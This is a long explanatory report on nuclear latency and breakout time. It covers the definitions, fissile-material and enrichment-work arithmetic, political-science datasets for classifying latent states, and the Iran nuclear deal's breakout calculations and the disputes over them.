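# Nuclear latency and breakout time as measures of how fast a follower could catch up

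## What latency, threshold state and breakout time mean

Nuclear latency measures how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could build one if it decided to. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan lists some of the policy questions that depend on it: how fast Iran could make a bomb from its uranium stockpile, whether new civil nuclear programmes bring states closer to weapons, and whether the powers in a disarmed world would need five days or five years to rearm.

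A threshold state is so close to a bomb that the main thing left is the decision to build one. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the time from that decision to a first nuclear explosive device at roughly three to six months. Breakout time is narrower. It runs from the decision to the day the state has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, and doesn't include building the bomb.

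Experts use these terms in different ways. The Wilson Center's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a workshop report, records that some participants asked for a precise definition of latency while others preferred a loose one. Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capability that accumulates without any weapons purpose, and call the deliberate version "hedging". On their rough scale, latency is more than two years from a weapon and hedging more than six months. This scale ties speed to motive, but motive doesn't always predict speed. They judge that Japan, which shows little public sign of a weapons plan, could probably build a bomb within months. Sagan's usage leaves out motive, which makes it better for measuring speed, since a centrifuge plant runs at the same rate whatever its owners intend.

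### Fissile material and how analysts count it

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Mined uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic mass) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that this is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit a very small difference in mass. Modern plants use hundreds or thousands of gas centrifuges in sequence, because each one raises the concentration only slightly. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5 percent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium starts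 at 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is above 90 percent.

The other route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can later separate that plutonium from the used fuel. A reactor alone does not give a state material for a bomb. Holdren regards reprocessing as more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

Many states have tried one route or the other and failed. A 2005 study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Sagan summarises, counted 18 countries that had taken an interest in centrifuges and only 7 that had produced material with them, after 14 years on average. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 countries succeeded, after an average of ten years. These figures show that fissile material has been hard to produce, but Sagan distrusts the averages as forecasts because they combine advanced industrial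 states with poor ones and because export controls have tightened since the early programmes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses the "significant quantity" as its benchmark for how much nuclear material is enough for one bomb. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The value is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, so it is not a physical minimum. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the advisers who proposed such values offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Some writers give 27 kilograms for uranium, including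 Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). This is consistent with the IAEA's figure because 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of the effort needed to separate the two uranium isotopes in enrichment, according to Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021). Heinonen estimates that producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

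Most of that effort comes early. In Holdren's worked example, producing a kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 SWU. A state that starts from reactor fuel at 5 percent has already done 71 percent of the work and needs only 58 more SWU. NTI's infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) illustrates this by treating enrichment as the removal of uranium-238. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent, but only about 130 more to reach 90 percent.

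Civil enrichment plants are also large by weapons standards. Fuelling one large power reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year, by Holdren's figures. The same capacity would produce nearly thirty significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year.

### What the treaty allows a latent state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises under Article II not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, according to the IAEA glossary. It also accepts safeguards under Article III, which are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article X lets a party withdraw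 on ninety days' notice.

A state can come very close to a bomb within these rules. Levite and Dalton point out that the treaty does not define "manufacture", and that neither the treaty nor safeguards forbid a state from stockpiling highly enriched uranium or plutonium under inspection. The negotiators understood this, and many of them believed that some governments would renounce weapons only if they could keep the option in reserve for an emergency. Levite and Dalton judge that a state within hours or days of assembling a weapon has presumably gone too far, but no text specifies where the limit lies. Under the withdrawal clause, a state with a breakout time under ninety days could give notice and, in principle, hold the material for a bomb on the day its obligations lapse.

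Safeguards provide warning, and the risk of early detection provides some deterrence. Inspectors look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Their mandate is tied to nuclear material, and Levite and Dalton note that no international body has a formal mandate to monitor the rest of a weapons programme, such as work on the explosive device or its delivery vehicle.

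Whether Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium is in dispute. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, calls the view that it does "pernicious" in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) and blames it for worsening the latency problem. Alvin Chew, in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), reads Article IV as allowing enrichment for civilian purposes. The treaty text covers the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not name enrichment, so the wording alone does not settle the dispute. Practice favours Chew, who lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as non-nuclear-weapon states that enrich uranium and comply with safeguards.

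### Four clocks

The time a state needs to get the bomb may refer to any of four intervals. All start with a political decision to build, but they end at different points.

| Clock | Stops when the state has | Main work it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | weapons-grade material for one bomb | enrichment or reprocessing |
| Time to a weapon | one working device | the above, plus weaponization |
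| Time to a deliverable weapon | a weapon that an aircraft or missile can carry to its target | the above, plus fitting the weapon to its carrier |
| Time to a small arsenal | several deliverable weapons | the above, plus more material, repeat production and military preparation |

The gaps between them can be large. Iran would need between a month and a year to turn fissile material into a working device, a step called weaponization, according to the estimates that Holdren considers respectable. A state may do part of that work while it is still enriching, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the two periods. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a Texas A&M University project, measures the time to a later point, when the state has a weapon it can deliver by conventional means.

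For the fourth clock, Sagan discusses a 2006 model by Robert Harney and colleagues, who broke a first uranium weapons project into 196 tasks. They estimated that a state starting with a stock of uranium ore concentrate would need six and a half years to build six weapons at a normal pace, or just under five years in a crash programme. Sagan objects that the model is based on American experience, so it assumes competence that many states lack, as well as testing and reliability checks that a state in a hurry might skip.

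Confusion about which end point an estimate uses can cause larger errors than anything else. Sagan notes that outsiders often say Japan would need six months to a year to build a nuclear weapon, while an internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years because it assumed new facilities and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile.

The start of breakout time is also hard to date. Sagan, drawing on the work of Itty Abraham, warns that a government may be undecided for years while its ministries and laboratories pursue different aims, so that no single day counts as the decision. Harney's team assumed that the state had made no secret preparations, and a state that had would need less time. Foreign governments learn of a decision only after it is made, so their warning time is the breakout time minus the time detection takes.

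The IAEA also publishes a "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon. It estimates one to three weeks for pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA uses these figures to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. They leave out final assembly and assume that every necessary plant exists, that the state has tested its processes, and that it has already built the non-nuclear parts of the device. A state that has yet to do this work would need longer to build a bomb.

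### Could a state do it eventually, or soon?

Sagan separates latency from nuclear self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency is how independently a state could run a long-term weapons programme. Latency is how quickly it could build a bomb from where it stands today, with whatever help and equipment it already has. A country with strong industry and many physicists but no enrichment or reprocessing plant may be largely self-sufficient and still be years from a bomb. North Korea was the reverse case, since datasets built on general industrial capacity rated it as not fully capable five years before its first test. Sagan adds that no state has built the bomb in complete isolation. Even the American and Soviet programmes drew on foreign scientists, and the Soviet programme also relied on spies.

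He shows the harm the confusion does by tracing two remarks by Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA. In September 2004 ElBaradei told the agency's general conference that, by some estimates, 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. That condition limits the warning to states that have already completed the hardest step. The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) quoted the parts about know-how and good intentions but left out the condition between them. Its opening line said that more than 40 countries could retool peaceful programmes to make weapons. In 2007 the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Greenpeace had already gone further in 2005, claiming that 35 to 40 countries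 could build weapons in several months and that ElBaradei had admitted it.

The second remark dates from October 2006, when ElBaradei was arguing for multinational control of enrichment and reprocessing. He warned that without it, another 20 or 30 states might become able to develop weapons in a very short time, and he called these "virtual" nuclear weapon states. Fox News correctly reported this as something that could soon happen, but several later writers reported that 20 or 30 such states already existed.

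Sagan is rather lenient with ElBaradei, though, since at least some of the exaggeration seems to have started with ElBaradei himself. CBS News' *Dozens Have Nuke Potential* reported that he had told *Le Monde* in October 2003 that an estimated 35 or 40 countries would need "just a few months" to make a weapon once they chose to abandon the treaty. Greenpeace's number and timescale both fit that interview better than the 2004 speech.

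The error matters for policy because restricting the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology would achieve little if forty states could build a bomb within months. Sagan cites political scientists who argued roughly this, using inflated counts of capable states. If only the few states with enrichment or reprocessing plants are close to a bomb, the restrictions help keep that number small. Ford holds that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to, and that prevention now depends mainly on influencing political choices. His first point is about what states could do eventually, not how soon. He too distinguishes between countries by their "closeness" to a weapon, and he worries far more about Iran than about Germany.

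Governments want to use all these measures to estimate how soon a follower, in this case a state without the bomb, could match a leader that already has it, if it tried. A useful estimate has to state where the follower starts and what counts as a match, which might be enough uranium for one bomb or a force that an enemy would have to plan around.

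## Deciding which states count as latent

Estimating how fast a latent state could build a bomb requires first deciding which states are latent. Political scientists have compiled lists since the 1980s, mainly for statistical work on why nuclear weapons spread and how they affect conflict. The lists range from 5 to 48 states. Much of the difference comes from whether the compiler looked at a country's general industry or at the plants that make fissile material.

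### Scores built from general industry

The political scientist Stephen Meyer compiled a pioneering list for his 1984 book *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*. He worked out what a country would need to run a basic weapons programme from its own resources. Sagan sets out Meyer's ten requirements: a mining industry, uranium deposits, metallurgists, steel, construction workers, chemical engineers, nitric acid, electricity, nuclear scientists and engineers, and specialists in electronics and explosives.

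Published statistics don't show whether a country's engineers are good enough to build a bomb, so Meyer used proxies he could look up. He counted a country as having nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years. He counted it as having electronics and explosives specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and television sets. These proxies are loose, since a television factory is evidence of electronics engineers but not of explosives specialists. Meyer found 34 capable states in 1982 using these tests.

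Richard Stoll extended the data and counted 48 capable states in 1992. Meyer had required uranium deposits in the country itself, but Stoll treated every country as having access to uranium from 1970 on. Sagan calls this a hidden assumption, but *Reactive Latency*, McKinney's 2019 Duke University thesis, quotes Stoll's explanation that any country could easily buy uranium on the world market. The rise from 34 to 48 therefore reflects both industrial growth and a looser rule, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

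Even if Stoll was right about the market, a state with natural uranium still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which none of the ten requirements covers. Stoll accepted that a state with "latent capacity" would still have to decide to build such plants. Building them took successful countries ten years or more, by the averages that Sagan cites, so many of Stoll's 48 states could have been a long way from a weapon. North Korea was much closer, yet it failed Stoll's test for 1992. The IAEA discovered that it had removed fuel containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

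Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the approach for an article published in 2007. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, cover 192 countries up to 2002. They dropped three of Meyer's indicators, including cement production and the size of the mining workforce, because too many countries would pass. They kept seven requirements:

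| Requirement | What Jo and Gartzke checked |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | known uranium deposits, or uranium the country has already produced |
| Metallurgists | production of crude steel or aluminium |
| Chemical engineers | production of nitric or sulphuric acid |
| Nitric acid | production of nitrogen fertiliser |
| Nuclear engineers | three years of running a reactor |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | production or assembly of motor vehicles, and production of radios or televisions |
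| Electricity | 200 megawatts of capacity, or output equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of oil |

A country gets one point for each requirement it meets, so the score runs from 0 to 7. Jo and Gartzke chose yes-or-no answers because they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or how many engineers would be enough. They published two versions of the score: one in which a country that stops making a product keeps its point, on the assumption that it still has the skills, and one in which it loses the point.

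Their score correlates at 0.987 with Meyer's index and at 0.910 with Stoll's. These correlations support the score less than they seem to, because all three measures use mostly the same proxies. For example, all three use car production to estimate expertise in explosives, so if it is a poor guide, they share the same error.

In 2001, Trinidad and Tobago scored five points by Jo and Gartzke's measures, meeting every requirement except uranium and reactor experience. North Korea scored four because it lacked enough chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists, even though it was a major exporter of long-range missiles and had already separated plutonium. The two requirements Trinidad and Tobago missed are the only specifically nuclear ones. Because every point has the same weight, producing steel, fertiliser and television sets could more than make up for having no nuclear programme.

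Sagan found other odd rankings. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and later dismantled them, and in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under inspection. It scored below Egypt, which had two research reactors, because it lost the points for chemical engineers and nitric acid. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the maximum score in 2001, although none of them had a nuclear power plant or any way to make fissile material. Most of the underlying figures come from the United Nations' statistical yearbooks, so a secretive state may also lose points for not reporting its output.

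Jo and Gartzke tried to account for the spread of nuclear knowledge with a separate variable, the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. Sagan considers this variable empty of content. Every country has the same value in any given year, so it cannot distinguish states with nuclear expertise from those without it.

Industrial scores are a poor way to identify states that could build a bomb soon, though they can serve as a rough control for economic development in a statistical study.

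### Counting the plants themselves

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach took a more direct approach in their Nuclear Latency dataset, published in 2015. They looked for every enrichment and reprocessing plant in the world, reasoning that fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Each row is a plant, not a country. The version described in *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016) has 253 plants from 1939 to 2012 and 19 columns.

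Fuhrmann and Tkach began with the 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor, since a country without one would be very unlikely to build an enrichment plant. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other public sources one country at a time. They included a plant in the dataset only if it had at least two independent sources. To rule a country out, they wanted at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued such plants. They ruled out 38 countries, which left 31.

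For each plant, the dataset lists when construction began, when the plant operated, whether it enriched uranium or reprocessed spent fuel, and which enrichment method it used. It also notes any military role, international inspections or joint ownership by several countries. If a country moved its enrichment work to a new site, the new site is listed as a separate plant. The dataset includes plants that were started but never ran, so researchers who want only working plants have to filter by the operating dates.

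Plant size is the most important column in the dataset for judging speed. Fuhrmann and Tkach used the IAEA's three size categories, which McKinney defines. A laboratory-scale plant tests whether a process works, a pilot plant is the forerunner of an industrial one, and a commercial plant runs at industrial scale. Of the 241 plants in the first published version of the dataset, about 40 percent were laboratory-scale, and the rest were split evenly between pilot and commercial.

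These categories describe a plant's role and are only a rough guide to its output. Israel and North Korea made enough material for bombs without any commercial plant. In the late 1970s Italy sold Iraq a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility, and American officials worried that even this would help Saddam Hussein build a weapon.

Fuhrmann and Tkach also coded whether each plant was covert, meaning that, judging by the public record, its builders began work without the outside world knowing. By this rule, 21 of the 31 countries built at least one covert plant. Plants that are still hidden do not appear in the dataset at all, so the list is most likely to be incomplete for recent years and for states under suspicion.

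A plant counted as having foreign help if another government had approved the transfer of important components or technology for designing, building or running it. About 70 plants in 27 countries met this test. The definition excludes supplies of uranium and sales that a private firm made without its government's permission, so a "no" in this column does not mean that the country did without foreign help.

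### North Korea in 2001, coded three ways

The same state can get very different classifications in the same year, depending on the scheme. The entry below for Meyer's test applies his requirements to Jo and Gartzke's data for North Korea, since the three things North Korea lacked were all on Meyer's list too.

| Scheme | What the coder checks | Result for North Korea in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer's test | whether the state meets all ten requirements | not capable, with at least three missing |
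| Jo and Gartzke's score | how many of seven requirements it meets | 4 out of 7, one point below Trinidad and Tobago |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach's facility rule | whether it has an enrichment or reprocessing plant in operation | latent only if a frozen plant counts |

North Korea had separated plutonium at its Yongbyon reprocessing plant, but kept the plant frozen until late 2002 under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States. A coder who accepts any finished plant would include North Korea for 2001, but one who requires an operating plant would have to leave it out unless there was evidence of another plant elsewhere.

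For measuring speed, plants that have been built should count even if they are shut down, because a state can usually restart a plant much faster than it can build one. Jo and Gartzke faced the same choice and published two scores, one that counts lapsed industries and one that doesn't. A facility list at least points the coder to Yongbyon, while the industrial scores make North Korea look weak because of its acid and car industries. Elsewhere in their codebook, Jo and Gartzke list the country as having had a weapons programme since 1982.

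### Weighting the evidence statistically

Adding up points assumes that each point is equally good evidence and that the coding has no mistakes. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object to both assumptions. They treat a state's "nuclear proficiency" as not directly observable and estimate it from its observable nuclear activities. The *v_clear_df* page, which documents a copy of their dataset, lists 8,086 rows, presumably one per country per year.

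ν-CLEAR uses item response theory, a method also common in educational testing. An examiner can't see a pupil's ability, only which questions the pupil got right. Some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong pupils from weak ones. In ν-CLEAR, states take the place of pupils and nuclear activities take the place of questions. Alyssa Martinec's slides *Almost Nuclear* make a similar comparison with legislators, whose votes reveal their ideology.

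A standard model of this type gives the probability that a state carries out a particular activity as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the state's proficiency, b is the difficulty of the activity, and a measures how sharply the activity separates proficient states from the others. When a is low, the activity is a noisy indicator, because many weak states show it and many proficient states don't.

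Suppose a strong state has θ = 1, a weak one has θ = −1, and two activities are equally difficult, with b = 0. For the activity with a = 2, the strong state has an 88 percent chance of carrying it out and the weak state 12 percent, so observing it multiplies the odds that the state is the strong one by about seven. For the activity with a = 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, and observing it multiplies those odds by only 1.6. Either activity would add one point under Jo and Gartzke's scoring.

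Smith and Spaniel estimate these weights from the data instead of choosing them in advance. Their Bayesian method gives each state a best estimate and a range of plausible values. If two states' ranges overlap heavily, a researcher has little reason to rank one above the other. Such ranges would help readers judge small gaps in a table like Jo and Gartzke's, where one point separates Trinidad from North Korea.

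According to Martinec, exploring nuclear weapons, running power plants and reprocessing are relatively noisy indicators in the model. The finding on reprocessing seems to conflict with Fuhrmann and Tkach, who classify a state as latent if it has a reprocessing plant. Reprocessing may be a noisy indicator because countries with modest skills can run a small reprocessing laboratory. The two projects also measure different things, so a reprocessing plant may be a poor guide to a country's general nuclear skill but still determine how soon it could have enough plutonium for a bomb.

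Martinec lists two technical limits. The model does not explicitly account for change over time, although a state's skill in one year depends on its skill the year before. It also does not account for correlations between activities. A state with reactors has spent fuel to reprocess, for example, so running reactors and reprocessing are not independent evidence of skill, and the estimates may look more certain than they should. A more basic limit for anyone interested in speed is that proficiency has no unit of time. ν-CLEAR can show that one state is probably more capable than another, but not whether either is six months or six years from a weapon.

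### Why the totals differ

Even researchers who count plants disagree on the number of latent states. The 2015 dataset lists 31 countries. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name, Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries with about 250 sites, based on further research with nuclear engineers. Both totals cover the period up to 2012, so the increase comes from revisions to the historical record, not from two more countries becoming latent since then. Evidence of one small laboratory is enough to add a country.

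Both totals also include every country that had a plant at any time since 1939, even if it closed the plant decades ago. The number of countries operating plants at any one time is much lower. In the 2015 data it peaked in 1987, when 22 countries, including some that already had nuclear weapons, were operating 99 plants.

In his book, Fuhrmann split the group by how much material a state could make. A state with partial latency could produce gram quantities in a laboratory, while one with full latency could produce enough for at least one bomb. In a review of the book, Sverre Lodgaard of the Norwegian Institute for International Affairs reports that 13 countries got as far as partial latency, 10 reached full latency, and another 10 went on to build weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up.

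The same records can therefore give different counts of latent states, depending on the definition. All 33 countries had some ability to make fissile material, and 23 of them never built a weapon. If latency requires enough material for a bomb, only 10 countries reached it without going on to build a weapon. Nelson and Sprecher (2010) used a stricter definition, counting only states without nuclear weapons that could make nuclear fuel in large-scale plants. That left five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

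Researchers also disagree about when a state stops being latent and counts as armed. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke date its possession of weapons from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. They date Israel's from 1966, while Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* treats Israel as latent through 1967. The one-year difference over Israel hardly matters, but the choice of date for India determines whether a country that had already tested a device counts as latent for fourteen years.

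### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Under the broadest rule, Yugoslavia counts as a latent state because it had a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade by 1966, and Japan and the Netherlands count because they have commercial enrichment plants. These facilities could produce weapons material at very different rates. A laboratory that separated ten grams of plutonium a year would need 800 years to accumulate a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, while Holdren's plant for fuelling one large reactor could make nearly thirty significant quantities of highly enriched uranium in a year.

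Separating partial from full latency removes the worst of this problem, since Yugoslavia's laboratory is no longer in the same group as an industrial plant. But full latency still covers plants that could take anywhere from days to several years to make enough material for one bomb.

A list of plants also leaves out material that a state has already made. South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium would have let it skip enrichment, whatever the condition of its plants. Stocks can change quickly, while these datasets have at most one entry per country per year. A state that spends six months building up a stock of partly enriched uranium can shorten its breakout time a great deal without opening a new plant, and its code in the dataset would stay the same. To work out a state's breakout time, an analyst has to know how much its plants can enrich or reprocess in a month, how much material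 it holds, and how enriched that material is.

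## Calculating breakout time: the Iran nuclear deal

To estimate the breakout time of a state that enriches uranium, an analyst divides the enrichment work it still has to do by the work its plants can do in a year:

breakout time (in years) = SWU still needed for one bomb ÷ SWU the plants can do per year

The calculation has four inputs. The number of centrifuges multiplied by the efficiency of each one gives the state's yearly enrichment capacity. The size of its uranium stock and the stock's enrichment level determine how much of the work is already done. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an explainer by a former US nuclear security official, compares the inputs to sliders. A negotiator can hold breakout time steady by allowing a larger stock and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse.

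Iran is the standard example because the United States made breakout time a central measure in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

### How the deal's limits add up to a year

In early 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet puts the average output of each at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, uses 0.8. At that rate, 9,000 machines produce 7,200 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would need a little over eight months to produce the 5,000 SWU that Heinonen gives for one significant quantity.

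The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect in January 2016. Iran agreed to it with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It limited all four inputs, as Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* and Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, describe:

| Input | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
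|---|---|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | about 19,000 installed, about half of them running | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching | 10 years |
| Efficiency | mostly IR-1s, plus about 1,000 more powerful IR-2ms | only IR-1s for production | 10 years, then gradual replacement |
| Size of stock | about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | nearly 20 percent at its highest | 3.67 percent | 15 years |

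Iran also agreed to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and to do no reprocessing for 15 years.

At 0.8 SWU each, the permitted 5,060 machines could do 4,048 SWU a year, so they would need about 15 months to produce a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock would shorten this. The stock is 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. Enriching each kilogram of that uranium to 3.67 percent took about 4.7 SWU, by the figures in the blog post *Coming Up Short*, so about 940 SWU of the work is already done. The permitted machines could do the remaining 4,060 SWU in twelve months.

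Heinonen confirms, in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, that the 300-kilogram cap was meant to produce a one-year breakout time. The calculation above matches that figure exactly, but this is partly luck. If each machine did 1 SWU a year instead of 0.8, the calculated time would fall to under ten months.

*Coming Up Short* also arrives at close to a year, but from different assumptions. It assumes that each centrifuge provides about 1 SWU and that Iran can add two cascades (connected groups of about 170 centrifuges) a month. It also assumes that Iran uses its low-enriched uranium wastefully, which adds work. This gives nine months, or nearer a year after allowing for the time needed to rearrange the cascades for higher enrichment. Since two quite different sets of assumptions give about the same total, reproducing the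 official figure doesn't show which assumptions the US government used.

Analysts can also reach very different estimates from similar limits. In 2015 Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, calculated a year for 6,000 centrifuges and the same stockpile, according to a critique of the negotiations from the think tank FPRI. The extra 500 centrifuges account for less than a month of the gap, so most of it must come from other assumptions, such as the output of each centrifuge.

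### Why the stock matters so much

In 2025, Iran Watch calculated how much enrichment work Iran would need to do for five weapons, starting from different materials. The last two columns below divide its totals by five to get the work for one weapon and estimate how long the 5,060 centrifuges allowed by the deal would take to do it, not counting the time needed to rearrange them.

| Starting material | Work for five weapons | Work for one | Time for one with 5,060 IR-1s |
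|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 19,464 SWU | 3,893 SWU | 11½ months |
| Uranium enriched up to 5 percent | 5,987 SWU | 1,197 SWU | 3½ months |
| Uranium enriched up to 60 percent | 561 SWU | 112 SWU | 10 days |

With enough 60 percent material, even the small, inefficient plant that the deal permitted could produce a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in under two weeks. Limits on centrifuges alone would therefore have done little to lengthen breakout time.

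These times apply only if the state has enough of the starting material. Samore estimates that one bomb takes about 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, or 200 kilograms at 20 percent, or 60 kilograms at 60 percent. The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of low-enriched material, well short of the 1,000 needed, so Iran would have had to do much of the enrichment from natural uranium.

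Iran Watch estimates that producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon from natural uranium takes 3,893 SWU, over a fifth less than Heinonen's 5,000. The estimates differ because Iran Watch assumes that Iran would need 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium per weapon, while Heinonen uses the IAEA's benchmark, equivalent to about 27 kilograms. Iran Watch allows slightly more work per kilogram, about 195 SWU against Heinonen's 185, so its total for 27 kilograms would be over 5,200 SWU.

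Neither amount is wrong, since the IAEA's benchmark is only a guideline for inspections. Iran Watch took its lower figure from a weapon design that had circulated on the nuclear black market, to which Iran had access. Using Iran Watch's figure instead of the IAEA's shortens the estimated breakout time by about a quarter, even if Iran's program is unchanged.

### Why US negotiators wanted a year

When the talks began, US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. According to Defense One, their negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

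The deal was meant to give other countries enough time to detect a breakout and stop it. Heinonen estimates that if Iran did not try to hide a breakout, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's governing board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors might have to rely on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and then spend another month confirming the result. Before the deal, three months of detection would have used up all of Iran's breakout time. With a breakout time of one year, it would leave nine months for diplomacy, sanctions or military action.

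This explains why three months was too short, but not why the target was twelve months instead of nine or fifteen. Politics probably had some influence. FPRI quotes Samore, formerly President Obama's White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, as saying that the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and US allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes breakout time as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's nuclear weapons capability, so officials could cite it in public debate without revealing intelligence.

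FPRI disputes that a longer breakout time is much use. The United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's plants. The remaining months would help only if Iran could be persuaded to stop partway, which FPRI considers unlikely. It suggests that a short breakout time might even deter Iran better, because Iran's leaders would expect an immediate attack, provided they believed the threat. A short breakout time also leaves foreign governments less time to check whether a suspected breach is real before going to war over it.

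### The dispute over stored centrifuges

The deal let Iran keep the centrifuges it removed, as long as they stayed in storage under IAEA surveillance. In June 2015, shortly before the parties completed the deal, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The New York Times* that Iran's real breakout time under it would be about three months. Samore and Harvard's Graham Allison replied in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. Kuperman then set out his arithmetic in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*.

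He halved the official twelve months to six, arguing that Iran could make a bomb with 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27. He cut it to four months by assuming that Iran would use some of its 20 percent enriched uranium, which it held in solid form and could convert back to gas. He then cut it to three by assuming that Iran would reinstall stored centrifuges, starting in the first two months with its 1,000 IR-2ms, which would nearly double its capacity.

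Allison and Samore answered that Iran would need weeks or months to reassemble the stored machines, and that inspectors would catch it immediately. Kuperman pointed out that he was describing an open dash for the bomb, in which Iran would expect to be caught. He is right that their point about detection doesn't address his argument, because early detection gives other governments more time to respond but doesn't slow the centrifuges.

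A better objection concerns how quickly Iran could reinstall the machines. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* estimated from Iran's record that reinstalling all 13,000 or so spare machines would take more than two years, since Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next. Rushing the job also tends to break centrifuges. But Iran had to build or buy the machines it installed in those years, whereas the stored ones were ready, along with their piping and electronics. In 2016 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the country could restore its earlier capacity within 45 days, and Heinonen considered this plausible.

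Later events also suggest that Iran's earlier installation rate understates how fast it could add centrifuges. *Coming Up Short* puts the rate in 2025 at about six cascades a month, or around 1,000 machines. That is twice the rate of 2012 to 2013, though by 2025 Iran had more experience and may have been using stockpiled machines.

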